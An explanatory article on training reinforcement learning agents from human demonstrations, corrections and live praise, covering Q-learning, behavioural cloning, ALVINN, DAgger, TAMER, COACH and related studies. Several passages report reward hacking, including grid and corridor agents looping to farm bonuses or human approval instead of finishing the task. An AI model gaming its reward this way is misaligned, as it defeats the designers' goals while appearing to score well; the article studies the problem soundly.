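# Learning from human demonstrations and evaluations in reinforcement learning agents

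## How an agent learns from reward, and what a person can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots and language models. In the textbook version, a programmer specifies the reward once and the agent learns the rest by acting, without further human help. In practice, people often help by showing the agent how to do the task (a demonstration) or by judging what it did (an evaluation).

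### States, actions and values

A state is what the agent can take into account about its situation at a given moment, and an action is one of the choices available to it in that state. For example, an agent might move one square at a time on a grid two rows high and three columns wide, starting in the top left square. Stepping onto the top right square gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, and every other step gives 0. The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are up, down, left and right.

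A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Suppose that under the current policy, the agent in the top left square is equally likely to go right or down. From the top middle square, it always goes right, onto the prize. If it first goes down, it then goes right to the bottom middle square, up to the top middle square, and right onto the prize.

Training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

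G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the straight route takes two moves and returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. The detour takes four moves and returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the usual formula:

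Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ Pr(s′|s,a) V(s′)

R(s,a) is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, each weighted by its probability. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values in s, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. In the starting square Q is 9 for right and 7.29 for down, so with a fair coin V is 8.145. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average there: +0.855 for right, −0.855 for down. If training now makes the policy go right every time, V rises to 9 and the advantage of going right drops to 0, although the move is exactly as good as before. (This oddity comes back with live praise, because people also tend to stop praising what they have come to expect.)

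At the start the agent has none of these numbers. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table of guesses and corrects one entry after every move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the agent moves from the top middle square to the prize, the entry for that move rises to 5. The next time it goes right from the starting square, that entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Value spreads backwards from the prize, one square per visit. Every correction is zero until the agent reaches the prize by accident, so an agent that explores at random can fail to learn when the reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only after a long run of correct actions.

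The agent still has to explore, commonly by taking a random action with a small probability and the action with the highest Q the rest of the time. Policy-gradient methods don't use a table. They adjust the policy's parameters directly so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. When the states are camera images or sentences, a neural network replaces the table.

### Why the written reward is often missing or wrong

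On the grid, the reward takes one line to write. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, observe that in physical environments a reward is often unavailable or too hard to design by hand. This difficulty arises even in everyday tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* (2021) mentions how much dressing someone wants on a salad, which a programmer couldn't set in advance because it depends on who is eating.

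A wrong reward can do more harm than a missing one, because training still increases the reward the agent collects. Suppose the designer of the grid finds learning too slow and adds a bonus of 3 each time the agent enters the top middle square. The straight route now returns 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Stepping in and out of the middle square forever returns 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so an agent that maximises this reward never collects the prize. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score through behaviour that the designers did not want. With a bonus of 2, the agent would still collect the prize, because the loop would return 10.5 and the straight route 11, but a designer would not see this difference from the two bonus values alone. Intermediate rewards of this kind are a standard way to speed up learning, and Najar and Chetouani note that designing them generally takes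 expert knowledge.

### What a person can supply

Someone who cannot write down the reward may still be able to do the task, or at least tell a good attempt from a bad one. Waytowich and colleagues classify the signals a person can give by who is in control. The person is in control during a demonstration, while during an evaluation the agent is in control and the person watches. A correction falls between the two, because the person briefly takes over to show the right action and then returns control to the agent.

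Demonstration requires the most from a person, who must be able to do the whole task from beginning to end through whatever interface the agent has. Najar and Chetouani point out that people with limited autonomy may be unable to move a robot's joints, and The Gradient adds the cost of equipment such as virtual-reality controls. Some bodies are too hard for anyone to control, such as a simulated creature with many joints and a nonhuman shape. But a demonstration supplies the right action for every state along the way, so a run of a hundred steps yields a hundred examples.

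Corrections require the same skill for shorter periods, but the trainer must also stay alert enough to anticipate trouble. They suit agents that can damage themselves or their surroundings, such as drones. Waytowich and colleagues doubt that corrections alone can train an agent on tasks that need millions of observations, because a person has to sit through them.

Live feedback is approval or disapproval given while the agent is acting, usually at the press of a button. The trainer only needs to understand the goal. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful comments. The agent can therefore, in principle, outperform its trainer. However, live feedback carries little information. Disapproval rules out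 one action without identifying the right one, so the agent must keep trying. If the agent acts faster than people react, it is also hard to tell which action the feedback was about.

Raters judge behaviour after the agent has finished it, either by scoring one piece or by picking the better of two. The Gradient holds that ranking is easier than rating, and that the merit of some choices is clear only at the end. For example, a first step to the right looks no better than a step down until the whole path turns out shorter and safer. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may take the rater more time or thought than a single judgement, because there are two clips to watch. Comparisons are attractive because a rater need only recognise a good result, which is easy when the goal is a prize on a grid but much harder when it is a joke.

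Zhang and colleagues also count high-level goals, records of where a person looks, and videos of people with no record of the actions taken.

### Where the signal enters

Najar and Chetouani distinguish four stages at which a person's advice can influence an agent: the reward, the value function, the policy and individual decisions. Since an agent uses its value function mainly to derive a policy, it is usually enough to distinguish between the policy, the reward and the choice of what to explore.

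A trainer who knows that the prize lies to the right of the starting square can change the policy directly. In one algorithm that works this way, each press of the approval button adds a fixed amount to the parameter for the action just taken: w ← w + αf, where f is the feedback. Pressing the button after the agent moves right makes that move more probable, even if the agent has never found the prize.

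The same press can instead count as reward. The agent then learns from R′ = R + Rʰ, where R is the environment's reward and Rʰ is the human's. As with the prize, the agent's updates pass the approval back through the Q-values, raising the values of the moves that led up to it. A reward can also come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human evaluations. Comparisons are usually used this way, by training the network to give the preferred clip the higher total reward.

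The trainer can instead suggest an action, such as "try right", without changing anything else. The agent follows the suggestion once and updates its values only after seeing the outcome. Demonstrations can serve the same purpose by leading the agent to parts of the task worth exploring.

The choice of entry point matters most when the trainer is mistaken. A bad suggestion wastes a trial before the environment's reward corrects the agent, which soon happens, whereas a bad reward, such as the bonus of 3, changes the goal of the training itself. Najar and Chetouani describe one safeguard, in which the human part of the reward is multiplied by a weight that shrinks over time. This requires a reliable reward from the environment, so it cannot correct the trainer's mistakes when human judgement is the only source of reward.

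### Imitation learning

The most direct route into the policy is imitation learning, which dispenses with the reward altogether. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is plain supervised learning, the procedure that also teaches a network to label photographs. The researcher cuts each demonstration into pairs of a state and the action the person took there, then trains the policy to predict the action from the state by minimising

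L = −Σ log π(a|s)

over all the pairs. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.3. The agent does not have to explore. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, name this as a reason why imitation often needs less data and trains more stably than reinforcement learning. The method remains in wide use in robotics, as Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, record.

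Learning from demonstrations has a characteristic weakness, which Pomerleau noticed early in his work on ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). ALVINN was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (1988) reports that the first version was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, with no human driver involved. Pomerleau hoped to train on real driving later, but saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to learn how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

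Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported a neural network that learned to steer from a human driver in under five minutes. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) gives the details. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the program paired each image with the person's steering direction.

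A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau created them with software that shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering direction to match. Each camera frame became 15 training examples, covering positions up to 1.75 metres to either side of the original. Training on long straight stretches could also make the network lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead everywhere. To prevent this, the program kept a stock of 200 varied road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time. The resulting networks drove on dirt tracks, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

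The method uses geometry to calculate what a road looks like from half a metre to the left and how to steer from there. There is no similar formula for a cup slipping out of a robot's fingers.

### Why small errors compound

Supervised learning assumes that the cases in use resemble the cases in training. A policy undermines this assumption because its own actions determine which states come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability e per step, measured on the states that the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts T steps, with a loss of at most 1 at each. The chance that the policy makes a first mistake during the task is at most eT. That mistake may lead to a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where in the worst case the policy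 incurs the full loss at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra loss can therefore be up to eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. A hundred unrelated predictions at the same error rate would produce 0.1 mistakes on average. Doubling T to 200 raises the bound to 40. At 1,000 steps it reaches 1,000, the highest cost possible, so it is no longer informative.

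*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the cost does grow quadratically on some problems. On many tasks, a mistake does less harm. On the grid, for example, a wrong step adds at most two moves. For such tasks the paper proves a bound of ueT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. But e must now be the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits, and ordinary demonstrations do not cover those.

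Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data. It runs the current policy, has the expert give the right action for each state the policy reached, adds these pairs to the existing data, and retrains the policy on the full dataset. ALVINN's shifted images also supplied missing data, without requiring anything more from the driver. DAgger doesn't rely on geometry to generate data, but an expert must be available throughout training, which Foster and colleagues point out can be costly or infeasible.

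Researchers still dispute how far errors compound in practice. Foster and colleagues proved that behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss above can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows only linearly in T. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and that the family of policies being trained includes the expert's own. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not worsen performance once they had scaled the reward to the length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found that errors depended strongly on task length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. It tentatively attributes the disagreement to the last assumption, suggesting that longer tasks hurt when the policy cannot represent what the expert does, however much data it has.

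Human demonstrators probably break that condition often. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated manipulation tasks and found that the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current image did. A policy that receives only the current image cannot reproduce such a person's behavior exactly. Nearly all large robot policies now predict a chunk of upcoming actions from one image. Lazzati and colleagues confirm that this reduces compounding error, but it does not eliminate the problem. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced small errors into such systems and found that the errors commonly grew in cases where it could determine the trend. It recommends training recovery explicitly by exposing the policy to deviations it must correct, much as Pomerleau did with his shifted roads.

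## Live praise and criticism: agents trained at Tetris, bowling and robot tasks

A trainer giving live feedback needs only to understand the goal and, unlike the expert in DAgger, doesn't have to always know the right action. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that learns from this feedback alone. People taught TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, and the agents never received the game's score.

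### Predicting the trainer's approval

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward that may arrive hundreds of moves later. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already done this work. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can foresee the trouble it will cause and presses the disapproval key at once. Because the trainer has already considered the long-term effects, the agent doesn't need to add up future key presses. It only has to predict how the trainer would react to each action it could take now.

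The prediction is a function Ĥ(s,a), an estimate of the approval H(s,a) that the trainer would give to action a in state s. In the 2009 version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing what the action would do. At every time step the program runs through the same loop:

1. It adds up the feedback h received since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts the approval it had predicted for the last action from h. The difference is the error, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it.
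3. It observes the new state and calculates Ĥ for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose one feature counts the holes that a placement leaves, all weights start at 0, and the step size for corrections is 0.1. The agent drops a piece that leaves two holes, and the trainer presses the disapproval key, which counts as −1. The predicted feedback, Ĥ, was 0, so the error is −1, and the weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. For the next piece, Ĥ is −0.2 for a placement that leaves one hole and 0 for a placement that leaves none, so the agent avoids the hole, and a single press has changed its play in every position where holes are possible.

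The program doesn't correct Ĥ when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked away or left. The agent keeps acting on Ĥ's predictions in the meantime. The agent also doesn't explore at random. Disapproval lowers the prediction for an action until another action looks better, and the agent tries that one next. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know about some actions or cannot judge them.

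Nine people who knew nothing about the features or the learning algorithm trained Tetris agents. *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* contains the script that Knox and Stone read to trainers without a computing background. The script allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real experiment. Each trainer practised on two agents, and the results come from the third. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. In Knox and Stone's own attempt with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm related to Q-learning, the agent had reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

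Then the agent stopped improving. Most trainers gave no more feedback after the fifth game and said they didn't think they could make it play any better. Other researchers had already used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects whole policies by their scores, to reach 586,103 lines per game, nearly 9,000 times as many. That method needed 3,000 games and showed no progress in the first 500. The Tetris agent trained with live feedback learned very quickly but levelled off at a much lower score, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that was due to the trainers' own limits at Tetris and how much to the model's.

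### Matching feedback to actions

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so a trainer can judge each placement before the next. Knox and Stone also tried Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has the speed to reach the top. There the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer pressed a key in response to one action, the agent had taken several more.

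They solved this by spreading each press over the recent past, according to how likely each action was to be the one the trainer meant. For Mountain Car, they assumed that people react after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. Nineteen people trained these agents. On average, the agents did better over the first five attempts than a Sarsa(λ) agent tuned for performance over 20 attempts, and about equally well afterwards. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than Sarsa(λ). The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

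Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, adapted the rule to a game of bowling on the Atari, a home video game console. They assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds. If the agent started an action at time t₁ and finished it at t₂, and the trainer pressed a key at time t, the action's weight is the probability that the delay lies between t − t₂ and t − t₁. With a uniform distribution, this is the number of seconds within the permitted range, divided by 3.8. For a press at 10.0 seconds:

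| When the agent acted | Delay before the press | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 to 10.0 s | 0 to 0.5 s, of which 0.3 s counts | 0.3 / 3.8 = 0.08 |
| 7.0 to 7.5 s | 2.5 to 3.0 s | 0.5 / 3.8 = 0.13 |
| 5.0 to 5.5 s | 4.5 to 5.0 s | 0 |

(Warnell and colleagues also give the lower limit as 0.28 seconds in one place, which would leave the middle row at 0.13.)

The bowling agent acted about 20 times per second, so one press covered 76 actions with a weight of about 0.013 each. Training then reduces the loss

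w × [Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

for every action with a weight above zero. Most of those 76 actions had nothing to do with the trainer's opinion. Over many presses, though, an action that usually comes shortly before approval ends up with a higher prediction than one that precedes approval and disapproval equally often.

The original TAMER compared the trainer's button press with the weighted sum of its predictions for the whole period. Suppose two actions have a weight of 0.5 each and predictions of 2 and 0. The sum is 1, so a press worth 1 produces no error and TAMER changes neither prediction. Deep TAMER moves both towards 1. Warnell and colleagues expected Deep TAMER's method to be closer to what trainers mean, since a person usually has a particular action in mind.

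The assumed delay matters a great deal. In a smaller comparison, Warnell and colleagues used a distribution from the original TAMER work, which concentrates the credit on roughly the last second. Eight agents trained this way did worse than the nine trained with the uniform range. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw, so the distribution gave the throw hardly any weight (under 0.01 for the action in the middle row). Most of the credit went to the agent's actions while the ball was rolling.

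### Fifteen minutes of bowling

In Atari bowling, the player moves up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way down the lane. Reinforcement learning agents played it poorly, probably because the score arrives long after the throw. Even after days of training, several methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

Warnell and colleagues gave the agent the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, which is far too much input for a person to train an agent on from scratch in a few minutes. They first trained a network on screens from random play to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. The trainers' feedback then only had to teach a small network to predict approval from those 100 numbers. People pressed a feedback key about once every 25 time steps, or on the order of 1,000 times in a session.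 The program stored every press and reused old ones to make a further correction every 10 time steps.

Nine people each played two games to provide a score for comparison with the agent's, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15. After 7 minutes of training, the average agent was scoring higher than the average trainer, and after 15 it had passed a professional game tester's score from earlier research. Six of the nine agents outplayed their trainers.

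Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which learned nothing useful, probably because a weighted sum of pixels captures little about a bowling lane. Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the score, also failed to learn the game within 15 minutes, and according to published results they still failed after 50 to 100 million steps. Deep TAMER beat the best earlier method for the game, which had used human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues suggest that bowling is hard to play well but easy to criticise, which favours feedback over demonstration.

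This is strong evidence that an agent can outperform its trainer, although two games give only a rough measure of how well a person bowls. It is weaker evidence about games other than bowling. Warnell and colleagues tested only bowling because sessions with people are expensive. Bowling also suits live feedback unusually well, because each throw is short and the trainer can see from the falling pins within seconds whether it was good.

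### How people actually use the reward

TAMER and Deep TAMER both assume that a person presses a button to judge something the agent has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had already tested how people behave when they control an agent's reward. They built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake. Sophie has to mix flour and eggs in a bowl with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

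Sophie learned by Q-learning. Eighteen people watched and used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1 whenever they liked. They could also click on an object to attach the reward to it, but the researchers only recorded this detail and the algorithm ignored it. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, and participants earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked alone afterwards. All but one taught the task successfully.

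Many participants used the reward to tell Sophie what to do next. When Sophie was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray on it was still empty, 15 of the 18 people rewarded one of these objects, although there was nothing to praise about either. They evidently wanted Sophie to pick it up. Q-learning cannot treat a reward as a suggestion, so it credited whatever Sophie had just done. Many people clicked on objects at first, then stopped because it didn't seem to work.

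The rewards were also mostly positive (69.8% on average). Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly, so her improvement doesn't explain the imbalance. Some told interviewers they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues add that people may have given up on criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

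The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to tire and give less feedback. Participants said that they gave more once they realised it was helping. Other studies have found that trainers' feedback tapers off. In either case, the reward for the same action changes during training, and an algorithm that assumes a fixed reward will mistakenly treat the change as information about the task.

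One response is to adapt the agent to these habits. Thomaz and Breazeal later made the agent undo its last action after a negative reward, so the trainer could see that the criticism had registered. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, reports that agents designed around people's habits learned faster. It also recommends that an agent show what it is about to do, for instance by looking at an object before reaching for it, so the trainer can comment in time.

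### When praise is treated as ordinary reward

A surplus of praise sounds harmless, but it can prevent an agent that maximises its total reward from ever finishing a task. Imagine a corridor with a goal three steps ahead. The trainer gives 1 for each step forward and, not wanting to be harsh, 0 for a step back. The session ends when the agent reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there is worth

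1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

while stepping forward and back forever is worth

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.6561 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The agent that learns best from this trainer will pace back and forth. A designer's badly chosen bonus caused the same kind of loop on the grid in the previous section. Here the trainer has approved only of the right steps, but the agent loops because the trainer doesn't punish the wrong ones. If the trainer had given −1 for each step back, pacing would be worth only 0.53.

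Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. To see how often trainers give enough positive reward to cause it, they looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents at Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total. With a discount factor of 1, repeating any loop with a positive total reward has infinite value, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can outweigh it. In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra reward of about 3.2 at the goal would be enough, but the trainer would have to know that it was needed.

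Discounting the future more heavily also helps. In the corridor, the goal becomes the better choice once the discount factor falls below about 0.755. At 0.75, the value used in Sophie's Kitchen, the straight route is worth 2.31 and pacing 2.29. Knox and Stone found that every earlier project on learning from human reward had discounted more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning, apparently without anyone noting this. TAMER chooses the action with the most approval now and ignores everything later, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. In the corridor, it compares 1 for forward with 0 for back, so it goes forward every time.

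To test the effect, Knox and Stone replaced 19 Mountain Car trainers with the approval models those trainers had produced. A reinforcement learning agent then learned from each model's predictions for 4,000 attempts, at discount factors ranging from 0 to 1. Attempts ended after 400 steps if the agent had not reached the hilltop. At a discount factor of 1, the final agents failed to reach the top under all 19 models, and at 0.99 they failed under 18. Yet under every model, the agent collected more predicted approval at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, which is reward hacking with human approval as the reward. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models, and all five were moving in loops.

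The trainers in that experiment had trained TAMER agents, which use only immediate approval, and might have behaved differently with an agent that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained agents live on a grid task with the discount factor being tested. They concluded from both experiments that human reward needs heavy discounting in tasks that end at a goal.

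Ignoring the future has drawbacks. An agent that has learned the goal can find another way when something blocks its usual path, and may discover a better route than any the trainer had thought of. TAMER's model records which actions the trainer liked, but not why. If a wall appears across the corridor, the model still predicts approval for walking forward until the trainer comes back and disapproves.

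### Praise as a label that may be wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, took feedback to be a statement of fact: the action was right or it was wrong. The trainer knows the right action, but some presses are mistaken. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each press is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is the best one is

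C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This formula uses only the action's own labels. With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out and leave 0.5. If C is 0.5, the trainer is pressing at random, and the result is 0.5 for any number of labels. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, extra praise makes the agent more certain without making the action more valuable, and the agent gains nothing by pacing up and down a corridor.

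Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learner, which uses the environment's reward to estimate how likely each action is to be best. The agent multiplies each of these probabilities by the one Advise derives from the trainer's labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the learner gives going right a probability of 0.3 and going left 0.7, but the trainer has twice labelled going right as correct. From those labels, Advise gives right 0.94 and left 0.06. The products are 0.282 for right and 0.042 for left, so the agent goes right with a probability of 0.87. As the learner gains experience, it can become confident enough to overrule a mistaken trainer.

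Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured total reward over 300 games on a scale where 0 is the unaided learner and 1 is the most reward possible. With correct feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the same feedback to the game's reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When feedback covered half the actions and was 80% correct, Advise scored highest in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.09 for the next best method. In Pac-Man it scored 0.13, below the 0.25 of a method that adds a decaying bonus for approved actions.

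These results are weak evidence of how well Advise would work with people, because the teacher was a program with a table of correct actions and a set rate of random errors. A person who misunderstands the task will make the same mistake every time. Under the formula, three presses based on one misunderstanding give a bad action a probability of 0.985. Griffith and colleagues also assumed each label belonged to the action just taken, and left delayed feedback for later work.

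A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that counting labels still converts them into values, which Griffith and colleagues had claimed to avoid. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the agent uses the count differently from a reward. It uses the count to decide which action is probably best and never adds it up over time.

### Praise relative to current behaviour

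Advise and TAMER both assume that a trainer's opinion of an action stays the same as the agent improves. Everyday experience suggests that it changes, since a parent who applauds a child's first steps does not applaud the child for walking a year later. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog.

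The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. In the first two rounds, the dog's behavior matched its description. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

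People praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. The first step of the third round was the same for all three groups, but its average rating was +9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does. Suppose the route across the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 9. While the dog crosses the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4. Once the detour is a habit, its advantage falls to 0, and after the dog has learned the shortest route, the detour's advantage is 6 − 9 = −3.

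The study only partly supports this idea. For a dog that always took the detour, the advantage would be about zero, but people rated the detour clearly negatively, and their ratings did not differ reliably from those for a good dog that got worse. Participants knew that the dog was supposed to be fast, so they may have compared the detour with the best route as well as with the dog's habits. The experiment is strong evidence against the view that feedback ignores the agent's past, but it doesn't establish that people report advantages.

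The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. The name refers to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. In COACH the trainer replaces the critic. After each action, the program changes the policy's parameters θ by

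θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where f is the feedback, α the learning rate, and ∇π(s,a) the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the action more probable. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the fact that rare actions get fewer chances to receive feedback.

For example, a policy with a single parameter θ might go right with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 this probability is 0.5, and the fraction in the update is also 0.5. With α = 1, one press of approval after a move to the right raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A second press raises the probability to 0.71. If the trainer then stops giving feedback, f is 0 and θ stays the same, so the agent keeps the habit. Under Q-learning, treating silence as a reward of 0 would gradually lower the action's value.

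If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The guarantee also holds for some of the excess praise seen in Sophie's Kitchen. Adding the same amount of praise to every action in a state makes no difference on average, because the extra pushes towards each action cancel out. The guarantee doesn't cover praise that favours particular actions for reasons unrelated to their value, such as a hint about what to pick up next.

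### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for feedback of +1, +4 and −1. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each press to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier.

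It also applied each press to actions further back in time, by keeping a running record of recent actions whose weights shrank at each step. For ordinary presses, the weights halved in less than half a second. For a +4, halving took nearly four minutes, so the trainer could use that button to reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it. The other two combined earlier lessons. For one, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. After the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball. For the other, the robot learned to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder after the trainer had taught it about each object separately.

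With TAMER, the same robot learned the three simple behaviours and failed at the other two. It tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones, and MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case that shows why. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but when they pressed the approval button once, it drove forward.

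TAMER treats each press as a measurement of how much the trainer likes the action. Suppose rapid presses have raised the prediction for staying to 5, while the prediction for driving forward is 2. A single press worth 1 then counts as an error of −4, and the correction can lower the prediction for staying to below 2. COACH avoids this failure because positive feedback always makes the action more probable. For the same reason, it depends on trainers not praising bad actions more than good ones, which the participants who rewarded Sophie for an empty bowl might well have done.

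One of the researchers trained the TurtleBot and knew how the algorithm used each button, so the experiment did not show how well COACH would work for untrained users, the people MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to serve. The researchers had also designed by hand the image features that let the robot find the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) replaced such features with a neural network that learned from raw pixels. It compared this version with the original COACH and with Deep TAMER in Minecraft, a three-dimensional game, where human feedback was again the only source of reward.

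## Demonstrations in games with rare rewards: Atari and Minecraft

In Tetris and bowling, human trainers gave agents the feedback that the score would normally provide. In some other games, the score works well as a reward, but points are so rare that an agent exploring at random never earns any. A person who knows the game can show the agent how to get them.

Suppose an agent has four actions and must choose correctly ten times in a row before it scores. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 tries. With twenty choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion tries. As on the grid, the agent learns nothing until it scores.

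To earn the first points in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a golden key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, a well-known Atari agent that combines Q-learning with a neural network, still scored 0 after 200 million frames, over a month of continuous play.

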